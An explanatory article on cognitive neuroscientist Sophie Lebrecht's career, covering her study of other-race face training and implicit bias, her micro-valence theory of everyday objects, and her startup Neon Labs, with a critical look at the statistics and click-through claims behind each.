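# Sophie Lebrecht's career: from cognitive neuroscience to Ai2 and Microsoft

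## Training in psychology and the study of faces and racial bias

Sophie Lebrecht is a cognitive neuroscientist who moved from university research to technology companies and then helped manage an AI institute. From 2023 to 2026 Lebrecht was chief operating officer of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Lebrecht and former Ai2 chief executive Ali Farhadi.

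Most of the dates below come from *Sophie Lebrecht*, a profile on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts. GeekWire's reporting is the source for the end of her Ai2 post and her move to Microsoft.

| Years | Organisation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | University of Glasgow | MA with honours in psychology, with an exchange year at UC San Diego (2003–2004) |
| 2005–2011 or 2012 | Brown University | Doctorate in cognitive neuroscience |
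| After Brown | Carnegie Mellon University | Postdoctoral researcher |
| October 2012–January 2017 | Neon Labs | Co-founder |
| October 2017–January 2020 | Xnor.ai | Director of operations; senior vice-president of strategy and operations |
| January 2020–August 2023 | Apple | Machine learning manager |
| August 2023–March 2026 | Ai2 | Chief operating officer |
| From March 2026 | Microsoft | Superintelligence team |

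At Brown, Lebrecht's supervisor was Michael Tarr, who studies how people recognise objects and faces. The entry *Michael J. Tarr* in Neurotree, a database of academic lineages, lists Lebrecht as Tarr's graduate student from 2006, a year later than The Org's starting date. It also dates Tarr's post at Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh, from 2009, so Tarr changed universities before Lebrecht finished. Lebrecht followed as a postdoctoral researcher, and signed a column for general readers, *Making Decisions at the Speed of Sight*, as a cognitive neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon. The Org also lists Lebrecht as a former visiting scholar at the Humboldt University of Berlin.

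Sources differ on the year of Lebrecht's doctorate. The Org and the Online News Association's speaker profile, *Sophie Lebrecht*, give 2011, but *Can Neural Signals for Visual Preference Predict Real-World Choices?* (Lebrecht and Tarr, 2012) lists the dissertation as a 2012 Brown thesis. For the dissertation itself, 2012 is the better date because it comes from Lebrecht's own formal citation. Lebrecht may have finished as a student at Brown in 2011. The dissertation, which followed Lebrecht's work on faces, dealt with micro-valence, the slight positive or negative feel of everyday objects.

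### The 2009 face-training study

People are generally worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. The most widely accepted explanation is that people who grow up mostly among faces of one race get more practice with those faces. African infants adopted and raised by white families come to recognise white faces better than faces of other races, much as white children do, which supports this explanation.

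Implicit bias, a separate phenomenon, refers to associations with a social group that researchers infer from behaviour, such as reaction times, rather than from what people say. The two often differ, and a person who reports no prejudice may still be quicker to link a group with unpleasant words.

In *Perceptual Other-Race Training Reduces Implicit Racial Bias* (2009), Lebrecht, Pierce and colleagues proposed that the other-race effect contributes to implicit bias. They suggested that people who have trouble telling members of a group apart also have trouble forming impressions of them as individuals, so an association with a few members spreads to the whole group. If so, practice at telling the faces apart, called individuation training, should weaken the bias.

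The team recruited 20 white volunteers from the University of Victoria in Canada and the local community, and randomly assigned them to two groups of ten. Everyone took the same two tests before and after the training.

One was a memory test. In each of three rounds, the volunteers studied 24 faces, half African American and half Chinese, for two seconds each. They then saw 48 faces and judged which were old and which were new. The score, d′ (d-prime), rises with correct recognitions and falls with false alarms, so answering "old" every time gains nothing. The test contained no white faces, so it measured only how well people recognised other-race faces, not the gap between own-race and other-race recognition that defines the other-race effect.

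The other test was a new measure of implicit bias, the Affective Lexical Priming Score (ALPS). A face appeared on the screen for a quarter of a second, followed by a string of letters, and the volunteer pressed a key to show whether the string was an English word. Half the strings were pronounceable non-words such as "malk". The rest were positive words ("love"), negative words ("hate") or neutral ones ("tree"). The measure is implicit because volunteers don't have to judge whether a word is pleasant or give an opinion about anyone. If an African American face calls up negative associations, the volunteer should recognise "hate" slightly faster and "love" slightly slower. The bias score is the average response time to positive words after African American faces minus the average response time to negative words after those faces.

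Training took five sessions of about 45 minutes, held every second day. In each session, volunteers saw eight new African American faces and eight new Chinese faces. All were grey-scale pictures of men aged 20 to 35 with identical hair and clothing, so volunteers could tell them apart only by their facial features. The individuation group learned a different letter key for each African American face and pressed "o" for every Chinese face. The categorisation group learned a different key for each Chinese face and pressed "o" for every African American face. Volunteers had to name the faces with complete accuracy before moving on. Both groups therefore saw the same African American faces and learned to identify individuals, but they differed in which race they had to individuate.

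Before training, the 20 volunteers as a whole responded more slowly to positive than to negative words after African American faces. After training, this difference had nearly vanished in the individuation group, but Lebrecht and colleagues report that it remained significant in the categorisation group. Recognition improved in both groups. It seemed to improve more in the individuation group, but the difference in improvement between the groups only approached significance (p = 0.079).

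Lebrecht and her co-authors put most weight on the relationship between each volunteer's improvement in recognising African American faces and the fall in their bias score. In the individuation group, volunteers who improved more tended to show a larger fall in bias, and differences in improvement accounted for 55% of the variation in that fall (r² = 0.55). In the categorisation group, the figure was 5%. The researchers concluded from this pattern that they had established "a causal link" between the other-race effect and implicit racial bias.

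### The strength of the causal claim

The study's design rules out some simple explanations for its result, such as familiarity with African American faces or practice at the bias test, because participants were randomly assigned to two groups that had equal exposure to the faces and repeated the same tests. However, the conclusion is stronger than the statistics justify. Several of the published p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect, do not match the test statistics printed beside them.

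| Comparison | Published result | p from the published statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Bias before training, all 20 volunteers (one-tailed) | t(19) = 2.27, p < 0.01 | 0.018 |
| Bias after training, individuation group (one-tailed) | t(9) = 0.232, p > 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Bias after training, categorisation group (one-tailed) | t(9) = 1.81, p < 0.05 | 0.052 |
| Recognition after training, between groups (two-tailed) | t(38) = 2.18, p < 0.03 | 0.036 |
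| Correlation of the two changes, individuation group | F(1,9) = 9.90, p < 0.01 | 0.012 |

The corrected value for bias before training is still below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, so there is still evidence that the volunteers began with a measurable bias. The correction matters more for the categorisation group, whose value rises from just below the threshold to just above it. The contrast between the groups relied on bias remaining significant in one but not the other, and with the corrected values it was significant in neither.

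All the bias tests were also one-tailed, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.035 and 0.10 for the first and third rows.

Finding a significant result in one group but not in the other is a poor way to compare them, because the difference between the groups may be well within chance. A direct test would compare how far bias fell in each group, and Lebrecht and colleagues report no such test for the ALPS. Their comparison of recognition after training also seems to have treated two scores from the same person as independent. They report 38 degrees of freedom (the number of independent pieces of information behind a test), which implies 40 scores, but 20 people in two separate groups would give only 18 degrees of freedom.

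Lebrecht and colleagues acknowledged the size of their sample and warned that group averages on tests of implicit bias are hard to interpret without very large samples, so they looked at change within individuals. Their reasoning has some force, since people differ widely in reaction times and comparing each person with their own earlier score removes much of that variation. But a correlation across ten people is also imprecise. An r squared of 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of 0.74, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.21 to 0.93. Lebrecht and colleagues also presented perception as one of many contributors to racial bias.

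Fisher's z converts the two groups' correlations to a scale on which their difference can be tested. The squared value for the categorisation group, 0.05, could stand for a correlation of +0.22 or −0.22, and the result depends on which. If the correlation was positive, z is 1.36 and the two-tailed p is about 0.17, so the difference could easily be chance. If it was negative, z is 2.21 and p is about 0.03. Because that correlation is itself indistinguishable from zero, its sign is a poor basis for a causal claim.

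The bias score also adds noise. ALPS had 144 trials, divided equally among three races of face. Half the trials used non-words and the rest used three kinds of word, so each volunteer saw only about eight positive and eight negative words after African American faces in each session. The score is the difference in response time between those two sets of words, and the change in bias is the difference between two sessions' scores. The score doesn't subtract the matching difference after white faces, so a volunteer who was slower to recognise the positive words on the list, whatever face came before them, would appear biased at the outset.

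Even a larger sample would not show whether better recognition caused the reduction in bias. The experimenters randomly assigned the type of training, but not how much each person improved. Volunteers who tried harder, or who were more willing to see the faces as individuals, might have improved at recognition and shown less bias without one change causing the other. Lebrecht and colleagues criticised earlier researchers for drawing causal conclusions from simple correlations, and said their own study differed because it correlated changes rather than fixed levels. That is an improvement, but a third factor can still cause both changes. The study is best read as a promising pilot.

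### Later research on individuation training

Much of the later evidence comes from young children in China, where researchers have tested the same idea, which they call the perceptual–social linkage hypothesis. In the first of these studies, *Individuation training with other-race faces reduces preschoolers' implicit racial bias*, children aged four to six looked at faces that blended Chinese and African features. They tended to classify the happy faces as Chinese and the angry ones as African. This bias fell after the children learned to tell five Black adults apart.

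*Perceptual Individuation Training (but Not Mere Exposure) Reduces Implicit Racial Bias* (Qian, Quinn and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies, with 32 and 56 preschool children. Implicit bias fell in children who learned to tell other-race faces apart, but not in children who only saw the faces. Explicit bias, the preference children state openly, did not change in either case.

The effect can also last for some weeks. *A Long-Term Effect of Perceptual Individuation Training on Reducing Implicit Racial Bias* followed 95 Chinese five-year-olds. According to a UC San Diego account, the children learned five faces by number, starting with two. This took 20 minutes on average, and they repeated the training a week later. Children who had learned Black faces still showed less bias against Black people 60 days after the second session. Children who had learned white or Asian faces showed no such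 change, which makes it unlikely that practice with faces in general, or attention from an experimenter, produced the result.

Qian, Heyman and colleagues (2022), in *Individuating multiple (not one) persons reduces implicit racial bias*, tested whether getting to know one person is enough to reduce bias. Sixty-six Chinese children aged four to six spent two minutes copying the movements of Black instructors on video. Half met four instructors and had to learn each one's name, while the other half met only one. The researchers then timed how quickly the children paired Chinese and Black faces with a smile or a frown. They expressed the bias as a D score, a difference in response times divided by their standard deviation, where zero means no bias.

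The average score fell from 0.55 to 0.06 among the children who met four instructors. It fell from 0.43 to 0.30 among those who met one, a change small enough to be chance. Here the researchers tested the difference between the groups directly and found it significant (p = 0.026, with 61 children in the analysis). Explicit bias fell in both groups this time, with the share of choices that favoured a Chinese person over a Black person dropping from 79% to 60%. The result may differ from the 2017 one because of the friendlier setting, in which every child had just played a game with a Black adult.

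A correlational study, *Racial Categorization Predicts Implicit Racial Bias in Preschool Children*, fits the same hypothesis. Children's implicit bias, but not their explicit bias, was related to how well they sorted faces by race.

These experiments make the general idea behind the 2009 study more credible, but they do not replicate it, because they involved small children, different measures of bias and much shorter training. Age may matter a good deal. Reviewing earlier work in 2022, Qian and colleagues wrote that attempts to reduce implicit bias in adults had met with "limited success", and suggested that programmes may work better in childhood, before attitudes harden. Lebrecht's volunteers were adults, so a reliable effect in them would have been an exception.

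Research with adults has also complicated the link between recognition and bias. In *The effect of implicit racial bias on recognition of other-race faces*, Trawiński, Aslanian and Cheung (2021) tested 53 white students at New York University Abu Dhabi, where students of many nationalities mix daily. The students memorised Asian and white faces and took the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort faces and words when a race and a pleasant or unpleasant category share a key. Students with more experience of Asian people recognised Asian faces better, as the experience account predicts. But those with a more positive implicit bias towards Asians recognised Asian faces worse, mainly among students who were good at recognising faces in general. Earlier work by Walker and Hewstone had found the opposite relation. The study included no training, so it cannot show that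 individuation training fails, but it is evidence against a simple rule that people who recognise other-race faces better also have more favourable associations with that race.

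## Micro-valence: the theory that everyday objects look slightly good or bad

Lebrecht's doctoral research moved from faces to ordinary objects such as mugs, clocks and chairs. Psychologists studying emotion and vision had mostly used pictures of things that provoke strong reactions, such as guns or roses. Lebrecht asked whether objects that most people would call neutral also look slightly good or bad. *Micro-valences* (2012), a perspective piece in *Frontiers in Psychology*, argues that they do. It sets out a theory and reports no new experiment. The co-authors were Lebrecht's supervisor Michael Tarr, the vision researcher Moshe Bar and the emotion researcher Lisa Feldman Barrett.

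### A scale with few neutral objects

Valence is how positive or negative something seems to the person who perceives it. The theory treats it as a continuous scale. A bloodstained weapon sits near the negative end, and nearly everyone reacts to it strongly and in the same way. A coffee mug sits near the middle, where reactions are much weaker. According to Lebrecht, Bar and colleagues, everyday objects near the middle still range from slightly negative to slightly positive. They call this slight valence micro-valence. An object could be exactly neutral, but few would be.

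"Micro" refers to the strength of the reaction, which can be weak and still have a reliable effect. In the article's example, a person reaches for a mug just as the phone rings and takes one seemingly at random. When the mugs are otherwise similar, a slight difference in valence could determine which one the person takes.

Social psychologists had long studied the attitudes that people, things and ideas call up from memory, such as the link between fox hunting and cruelty. In the bolder part of their theory, Lebrecht and her co-authors argue that the visual system computes valence automatically as it recognises an object, and that valence is part of the object's mental representation, just as shape and colour are. This would make valence more than a judgement people add after recognition. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, use "micro-valence" in another sense, for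 different kinds of evaluation, such as pleasantness and moral goodness, that combine into an overall valence.

### Visual features and learned associations

According to the theory, micro-valence has two sources, one of which is the object's appearance. In earlier experiments by Bar and others, people making quick judgements preferred curved objects to sharp or jagged ones, even when the objects were unfamiliar and so had few associations. Bar and Maital Neta had suggested that sharp objects look like potential threats. Colour, material and symmetry may also affect micro-valence.

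The other source is experience. In Lebrecht and Tarr's research, people rated telephones that resembled bedroom phones more positively than those that resembled office phones. Lebrecht, Bar and colleagues' explanation is that seeing an object reactivates memories of the places and people that go with it. Most objects turn up in many settings, so these associations build up over a lifetime.

The two sources may also affect each other. A person may form good associations more easily with a shiny, curved teapot than with a dull, angular one. Associations can also change which features a person prefers, so someone who likes apples more than bananas may come to prefer green to yellow. Leder, Tinio and Bar (2011), in *Emotional valence modulates the preference for curved objects*, likewise found that the preference for curves depends on the object's emotional valence.

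Lebrecht and her co-authors suggest that experience usually counts for more than appearance, but they give no rule for combining the two. This makes the theory hard to refute with any single rating, because good memories can always explain why someone likes a jagged object. The theory predicts more firmly that people who share a culture will agree to some extent about which mugs or telephones look better. The researchers say that their ratings were consistent within and between people, which would rule out random variation around neutral.

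### Valence, preference and beauty

In this theory, a preference is a choice shown in behaviour, and valence only partly determines it. Before choosing, a person also compares the options and weighs them against current goals. Someone may see one mobile phone as more positive than another but buy the second because it has better features. An object's valence may also contribute to an aesthetic experience, but it cannot account for all of it.

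This distinction makes micro-valence difficult to measure, because researchers can observe choices but not valence itself. *Le problème difficile de la conscience* (Mentec, 2025), a lecture by a researcher at the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes one method, the birthday task. In one block of trials, people pick the everyday object they would rather keep as a birthday present, and in another they pick the one they would rather reject. The researchers combine the two sets of choices into a micro-valence score for each object.

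A present costs the chooser nothing, so the choice probably reflects liking more closely than a purchase would. But people may still keep whatever they would find most useful, in which case the score would measure preference in the theory's sense, which includes valence as only one part.

### Laboratory claims in the 2012 essay

Lebrecht described several experimental findings in the *Inside Science* essay. Most people, she wrote, detect a negative valence "as early as 17 milliseconds" after seeing a gun. People from the same culture or background tend to perceive similar valences. People are more likely to choose objects they perceive as positive, even when the objects are novel shapes or scrambled pictures. Brain scans show valence along a continuum, including in regions that process only visual information.

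The essay gives no sample sizes, experimental designs or statistics. None of these experiments seems to have appeared as a full journal paper. The two scholarly articles from 2012 cite a conference abstract and Lebrecht's dissertation for some of the claims.

| Claim | Source given in the 2012 publications |
|---|---|
| Bedroom-style telephones rate more positively than office ones | Abstract in the *Journal of Vision*, 2010 |
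| Ratings agree within and between people | Same abstract |
| People detect a gun's negative valence at 17 milliseconds | None |
| People choose positive objects, scrambled objects and novel shapes more often | None |
| Brain activity tracks the valence of everyday objects | Lebrecht's 2012 dissertation, for related brain-imaging results |

The 17-millisecond figure probably means that people could judge a gun after seeing it for 17 milliseconds, since that is the shortest time a standard computer screen, which refreshes 60 times a second, can show a picture. Their brains would have kept processing the picture after it disappeared, so the result would not show that they computed its valence within 17 milliseconds. Recordings of electrical brain activity suggest a slower process. In *Parallel processing of distinct facial signals for the rapid evaluation of social agents*, activity began to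 match people's valence ratings of faces about 90 milliseconds after the face appeared. The use of faces instead of guns is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

The significance of the finding about choice depends on how the researchers measured valence. If they inferred it from choices, as in the birthday task, it is hardly surprising that people chose the positive objects. The finding would mean more if they used a separate measure, such as reaction times. The essay says only that participants responded in a way that indicated their unconscious perception.

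*Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* (Mattek, Burr and colleagues, 2020) provides independent evidence for something like the brain continuum. The researchers scanned 32 people viewing faces, scenes and sentences, and analysed data from the 26 who kept still enough. They found a gradient of valence along the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise faces and objects. However, their items ranged from clearly positive to clearly negative, and they treated the neutral ones as a single group, so the study did not test for slight differences among everyday objects.

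Activity in a visual area is also weak evidence that the visual system computed the valence. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain cell activity by several seconds. Another part of the brain could evaluate an object and send the result back to visual areas well within that time.

Some later researchers nevertheless treat the theory as established. The review *The unity of sense and mind* cites the *Frontiers* article as support for saying that people automatically evaluate even mugs and ketchup.

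### Whether the brain must evaluate everything

Lebrecht also argued from theory that the brain evaluates every object. In the essay, a gunman bursts into a coffee shop, and the customers know at once that the gun is dangerous. The customers had no warning about which object to evaluate, so Lebrecht reasons that their brains must already have been evaluating almost everything.

In a 2012 article in *BioScience*, Lebrecht and Tarr argue more generally that vision must process all objects and scenes for valence. Many neuroscientists held that the brain works out valence only for objects with strong valence or high social importance. Lebrecht and Tarr object that to single out those objects, the brain would need to know beforehand that their valence was strong or important. They add that the processing must be unconscious, because people can consciously inspect only a small part of what they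 see.

The argument shows that some process has to run on everything a person sees, but that process could be much simpler than the one Lebrecht and Tarr propose. Vision might check each object for a few signs of danger or reward, such as a sharp point or an angry face, and evaluate only the objects that show one. A mug would show none of these signs, so it would receive no valence. Lebrecht and Tarr cite research on whether infants have an evolved mechanism for detecting spiders, and a check like this could use that kind of specialised detector.

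A defender of the theory could reply that a visual screen might give every mug a faint score, just as a smoke detector has to measure even small amounts of smoke to sound at the right level. But a score below the threshold might have no further effect, whereas micro-valence is supposed to be part of how a mug looks and to help determine which one a person picks up. Associations raise a further difficulty, because the brain can hardly retrieve memories of bedroom telephones before it has at least roughly recognised a telephone, and a quick alarm for danger would have to work without many of those memories. The case for micro-valence therefore has to rest on experiments with ordinary objects.

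### Later tests in Brussels

Much of the recent work on micro-valence comes from Axel Cleeremans's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles, which studies whether all conscious experience has some valence. If it does, people's feelings about objects should affect how similar those objects seem.

Mentec, Ivanchei and Cleeremans (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Role of Micro-Valence in Conscious Perception*, with 149 participants and 120 pictures of everyday objects. Participants did the birthday task and also judged similarity, either by picking the odd one out or by arranging pictures so that similar objects lay close together. The researchers compared the distances between objects on the two measures and found that objects with similar valence also tended to be judged similar.

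This could happen simply because objects that look alike appeal to people to a similar degree. To check, Mentec and colleagues ran the same pictures through artificial neural networks trained to classify objects. The early layers of such a network respond to simple features such as edges, and the deep layers respond to whole objects. The visual features that the networks captured did not fully account for the link between valence and similarity.

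The result supports the idea that valence is part of how people compare everyday objects. It is weaker evidence that valence is part of how people see them, because a network trained only to classify objects lacks much of what people know about them. For example, two objects might seem alike because both are useful or expensive, and people might want to keep both for the same reason. The group has since reported that the link persists when people judge similarity under time pressure, which makes slow deliberation a less likely explanation.

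The study also found that micro-valence correlated with activity in the early layers of the networks, which the preprint calls surprising. Ivanchei, Mentec and Cleeremans obtained a similar result in *Evaluation in early visual processing* (2025). Their participants chose one of three neutral objects, such as cups or lamps. Some received no instructions on how to choose, while others were told to choose by usefulness, by appearance or under time pressure. Differences in valence between the objects correlated with differences in the first layer of the network, and neither contrast nor luminance alone explained the correlation.

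When people chose between different kinds of object, however, their choices mainly reflected how useful the objects seemed. Visual features mattered again when people were told to judge by appearance. This fits the theory's separation of valence from preference, but it also confirms the weakness of measuring valence through choices, since a task that compares cups with lamps may largely measure usefulness. Choices between objects of the same kind therefore give clearer evidence.

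The group also tested whether people can separate valence from colour. In *Early computation of valence* (2025), Mentec, Malaise and Cleeremans had people sort smiling and frowning icons as quickly as possible, 41 of them by valence and 40 by hue. Both sets of participants did better when only the feature they were sorting by changed than when valence and hue both varied at random. Apparently they could not ignore one feature while judging the other, which suggests that people process the two together. But the icons are designed to convey emotion, and participants could sort them by the curve of the mouth, so the experiment is evidence about valence in general more than about the slight valence of everyday objects such as mugs.

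### Predicting valence from vision alone

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) measured how much of people's emotional response to a picture can be predicted from its visual content. They used 180 neural networks, most trained only on images and none trained to predict feelings. For each layer of each network, they fitted a statistical model to predict people's average ratings from the layer's activity, then tested it on pictures left out of the fitting. Their main set contained 900 photographs of scenes, objects, people and animals, rated for valence, arousal (how stirring the picture is) and beauty.

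The 72 networks trained to recognise objects predicted average valence ratings with a mean correlation of 0.66. This amounts to 45% of the variance between pictures that is not due to disagreement among the raters, compared with 57% for beauty. The paper's title refers to "a majority of variance", which is true of the average across all the ratings (53.5%) but not of the average network's predictions of valence. Only 17% of individual people matched the group's valence ratings less closely than those predictions did.

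These results support one part of Lebrecht's theory. The features that a system learns for visual recognition also contain much of the information needed to predict valence, so human vision could in principle compute valence while recognising things. But the networks did not evaluate anything themselves. Conwell and colleagues linked the features to feelings by fitting their models to human ratings. A network may learn to distinguish snakes from other animals, and the fitted model can then predict that people will dislike snakes, whatever the source of that dislike. The photographs also showed much more than the everyday objects that the theory is about.

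The deepest layers gave the best predictions, whereas the Brussels group found its correlations in the earliest ones. The choice of pictures may explain the difference. What a picture shows matters most when comparing a snake with a sunset, and deep layers represent that best. Two cups are the same kind of object, so they differ mainly in surface appearance. If this is right, appearance and meaning both contribute to valence, as Lebrecht and her co-authors proposed, but their balance depends on which objects are compared.

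Other results limit what researchers can infer about human valence from networks. *Assessing the Alignment of Popular CNNs to the Brain for Valence Appraisal* (2025) compared common vision networks with people's judgements and brain scans, and concluded that the networks "struggle to go beyond simple visual processing". In the study by Conwell and colleagues, the best network trained on both images and captions explained 87% of the explainable variance across the ratings, against 73% for the best network trained on images alone. Networks trained with captions kept an advantage when the researchers matched the training data and design, which suggests that part of an image's valence depends on meaning that language helps to capture.

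### Micro-valence and attention

Lebrecht and her co-authors also proposed that the purpose of micro-valence is to steer people towards slightly positive objects and away from slightly negative ones. *Attentional biases by induced microvalence in novel objects*, Manaligod's thesis at the University of British Columbia, tested whether such objects get priority in attention. Manaligod first gave people experience with novel shapes, designed to create slight likes and dislikes. People then saw a shape with one eye while a pattern shown to the other eye temporarily hid it. If micro-valence attracts attention, shapes that have it should reach awareness sooner.

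People rated some of the new shapes as more pleasant than others from the start, as the theory predicts. But these differences shrank with experience, and the shapes with micro-valence gained no priority in attention. The experiment counts against the stronger proposal that slight likes and dislikes help determine what a person notices, though they may still affect a choice between objects the person has already noticed.

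## Neon Labs, Xnor.ai and Apple, 2012 to 2023

Lebrecht began turning the research on micro-valence into a business while still a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon. The plan was to predict which frame of an online video would attract the most clicks as its thumbnail, the still image shown before the video plays.

The first support came from Innovation Corps (I-Corps), a programme in which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) teaches scientists to find out whether anyone would pay for their research. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Valence Perception*, the NSF gave the team $50,000 for six months. Lebrecht was the entrepreneurial lead. The other members were Michael Tarr; Babs Carryer, an entrepreneur based at the university; and Thomas Kubilius, who taught design there.

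I-Corps teams had to state a hypothesis about their market and test it by talking to potential customers. In an interview with The White House (2012), Lebrecht said this suited a scientist's training, but that revenue was one of the biggest challenges for someone who had started with "no business expertise". Talks with companies such as YouTube and Hulu led the team to focus on thumbnails. The companies wanted visitors to stay longer and watch more videos, each of which was a chance to show advertisements.

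Lebrecht and Tarr announced in a November 2012 *BioScience* article that they were developing web software to select "the digital image with the most positive valence", which they said would get the most clicks. The article contains no data on clicks.

### Founders and funding

Neon Labs dates from 2012. A 2016 company press release, *Neon Pro Boosts Clicks Likes and Shares for Videos and Images*, names Lebrecht and Tarr as the founders. *Welcoming Neon*, by the investor John Burke, also names Sunil Mallya, an engineer who had worked at the games company Zynga, as a co-founder. Lebrecht was the first chief executive, and Tarr was senior technical adviser.

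Burke had taught Lebrecht's I-Corps class with Jon Feiber and Steve Blank, and all three invested. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Startup, Neon, Secures VC Seed Funding* (2013) announced a first round in April 2013, led by Burke's firm, True Ventures. Carnegie Mellon and Brown jointly owned the underlying technology and licensed it to Neon. In the second half of 2013, Neon also had a $150,000 small-business grant from the NSF, with Lebrecht as principal investigator, according to Inknowvation, a site that tracks such grants.

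Carnegie Mellon University's *IGN Taps Carnegie Mellon Startup Neon Labs for 30 Percent Boost* reported that Neon raised a further $4.1 million in July 2014. Mohr Davidow Ventures led the round. Gage, writing in *The Wall Street Journal*, put the total raised at about $5 million. Neon's best-known customer was IGN Entertainment, a media publisher with 48.7 million visitors a month. Neon also worked with Brightcove, which hosts videos for other companies.

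### How Neon chose an image

Two patent documents describe the method. They cover what the inventors wanted to protect, so the product may not have used every part.

Neon first needed a set of frames with known scores. Carnegie Mellon's patent *Automated Thumbnail Selection for Online Video* (Lebrecht, Tarr and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of the birthday task that uses video frames. Volunteers briefly saw three frames from one video and clicked the video they would most like to watch, or, in another block, the one they would least like to watch. A frame's "valence score" was its number of "most" choices minus its number of "least" choices. By the end of the 2013 grant, Neon had collected judgements on 16,200 frames, according to Grantome, a database of research grants.

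The patent also describes scores based on brain scans of activity in and around the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove towards the front of the brain. This is not a visual area, so even if the activity predicted clicks, it would do little to support Lebrecht's theory that the visual system itself computes valence.

To score a new frame, the software found reference frames with a similar overall appearance and used their scores. Neon later turned to deep neural networks trained on people's responses. The company's own patent application, Desnoyer, Lebrecht and colleagues (2016), in *Selecting a High Valence Representative Image*, describes how such a system could process a video:

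1. The publisher submits a video. The software discards frames that are blurred, full of text, mostly one colour or close to a change of scene.
2. It scores a sample of the remaining frames, perhaps eight out of 1,000, and then takes more frames from the parts of the video that scored well.
3. It keeps several high-scoring frames that look different from one another.
4. It shows different frames to different visitors and records who clicks.
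5. It uses those clicks to decide which frame to show to later visitors.

According to Gage, if the software's first choice didn't do at least 5% better than the customer's own image, the software replaced it with the next-ranked frame. Speed mattered because publishers had about 12 hours while a video was popular, Lebrecht told Gage. Publishers could also choose from the top-rated frames themselves, according to a Neon Labs product page. Streaming Media's *Neon Demonstrates Live Video Thumbnail Creation Service at NAB* reported that a version for live broadcasts made a new thumbnail every minute.

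By July 2016 Neon was giving each image a "NeonScore" from 0 to 99 and offering a free web version. It advertised the world's largest dataset of human responses to images, with 3.99 billion data points. It reached that number by multiplying 3.9 million images by the thousand or so features measured in each, so the figure does not measure how many human judgements Neon had collected.

### The reported gains in clicks

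Neon and its partners reported large gains in click-through rate (the share of people shown an image who click on it) and in related measures such as video views.

| Date | Reported gain | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | "Significantly" more clicks, no figure | A web designer's choice; the gain over a random frame was larger | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 2013 | 20–150% more views | YouTube's default thumbnail | Neon's grant report, in Grantome |
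| July 2014 | 30% better "clickability" on average | Not stated | IGN's vice-president of technology, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 2014 | Up to 100% more engagement | Images chosen by people | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 2014 | 59% more viewers | The other thumbnail in a single example | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 2016 | 30% or more, described as common | Not stated | Neon Labs |

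Neon also told customers to expect 5% to 30% more revenue from their videos. All these figures come from the company, its university or a customer quoted in a press release. Neon clearly compared thumbnails, and its software could run controlled tests by showing different images to different visitors. But none of the announcements gives the numbers of videos and viewers or describes how Neon assigned viewers to thumbnails. No controlled comparison seems to have appeared in a scientific journal.

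The missing details matter because testing several images and reporting the winner can produce a gain by chance. Suppose four frames each have a true click-through rate of 2%, and 1,000 people see each one. Each frame would get 20 clicks on average, but the one with the most clicks would average between 24 and 25, making it look about 23% better than it is. To avoid this, Neon would have to choose the winner with one group of viewers and measure its click-through rate with another.

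Even a real gain could come entirely from the testing rather than the valence scores. A publisher that tested four random frames and kept the best would probably do better than one that used a single frame. The fairest test of Neon's science would compare its top-scoring frames with random frames that went through the same filtering and the same number of trials.

Neon's 2013 YouTube result was also measured against a default that soon changed. In October 2015, Google's *Improving YouTube video thumbnails with deep neural nets* described a neural network for rating frames. Google trained it to distinguish thumbnails that creators had made for popular videos from frames picked at random. In 2016, Neon still claimed to get more clicks than YouTube's automatic choices, but gave no figures.

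### Whether positive valence leads to clicks

In the *Inside Science* essay, Lebrecht wrote that images with a positive valence "will generate higher clickthrough rates", but again gave no data. Because of how Neon measured valence, its reported gains would not establish this even if they were all real.

The volunteers chose the video they most wanted to watch, rather than rating how pleasant a frame looked. That choice is close to the decision to click. In Lebrecht's terms, the score therefore measured preference. If the scores predicted clicks, that would show that one group's quick choices predict another group's choices. This could be very useful to a publisher, but it would provide little evidence about whether slight feelings of good or bad cause people to click.

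Subtracting the "least" choices may even make the score a worse guide to clicks. If 100 people judge two frames, 45 might most want to watch the video behind the first and 40 might least want to, giving it a score of 5. The second might get 25 "most" choices and 10 "least" choices, for a score of 15. The software would rank the second frame higher, although the first appeals strongly to more people. Someone who dislikes a thumbnail can only ignore it, so a frame that divides opinion could get more clicks than one that most people find mildly pleasant.

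People also click on things that alarm them. A burning house on a news site may attract more clicks than a pleasant street, though hardly anyone would call the fire attractive. Desnoyer and colleagues describe raising a frame's score for a smile and lowering it for frowning or crying, which could make such pictures rank lower. Asking people what they want to watch would partly solve the problem, since they could choose the fire, but the score would no longer measure positive valence.

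Lebrecht's later explanations also went beyond liking. She told Gage that human editors tend to pick pictures that look composed and finished, while viewers are drawn to missing information, such as a face looking off to the side or a player about to shoot. That attraction sounds more like curiosity than pleasure. In 2016 Neon listed "instability" and "incompleteness" among its "valence" features, so by then the company seems to have been using "valence" for almost anything that made people click.

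A little outside evidence favours positive images. The company Realeyes describes an experiment in which a thumbnail from a video's "happy-peak" increased people's attention to the video. But the researchers measured attention, using webcams, rather than click-through rates, and they did not test Neon's software.

### The end of Neon

According to the Online News Association's profile, Neon won an Edison Award for innovation, and *Fast Company* put Lebrecht on its list of the most creative people of 2015. In August 2015, the World Economic Forum chose the company as a Technology Pioneer (Carnegie Mellon University, *World Economic Forum Selects CMU BrainHub Startup as Technology Pioneer*, 2015). These awards recognised a promising business and are not evidence that the valence scores worked.

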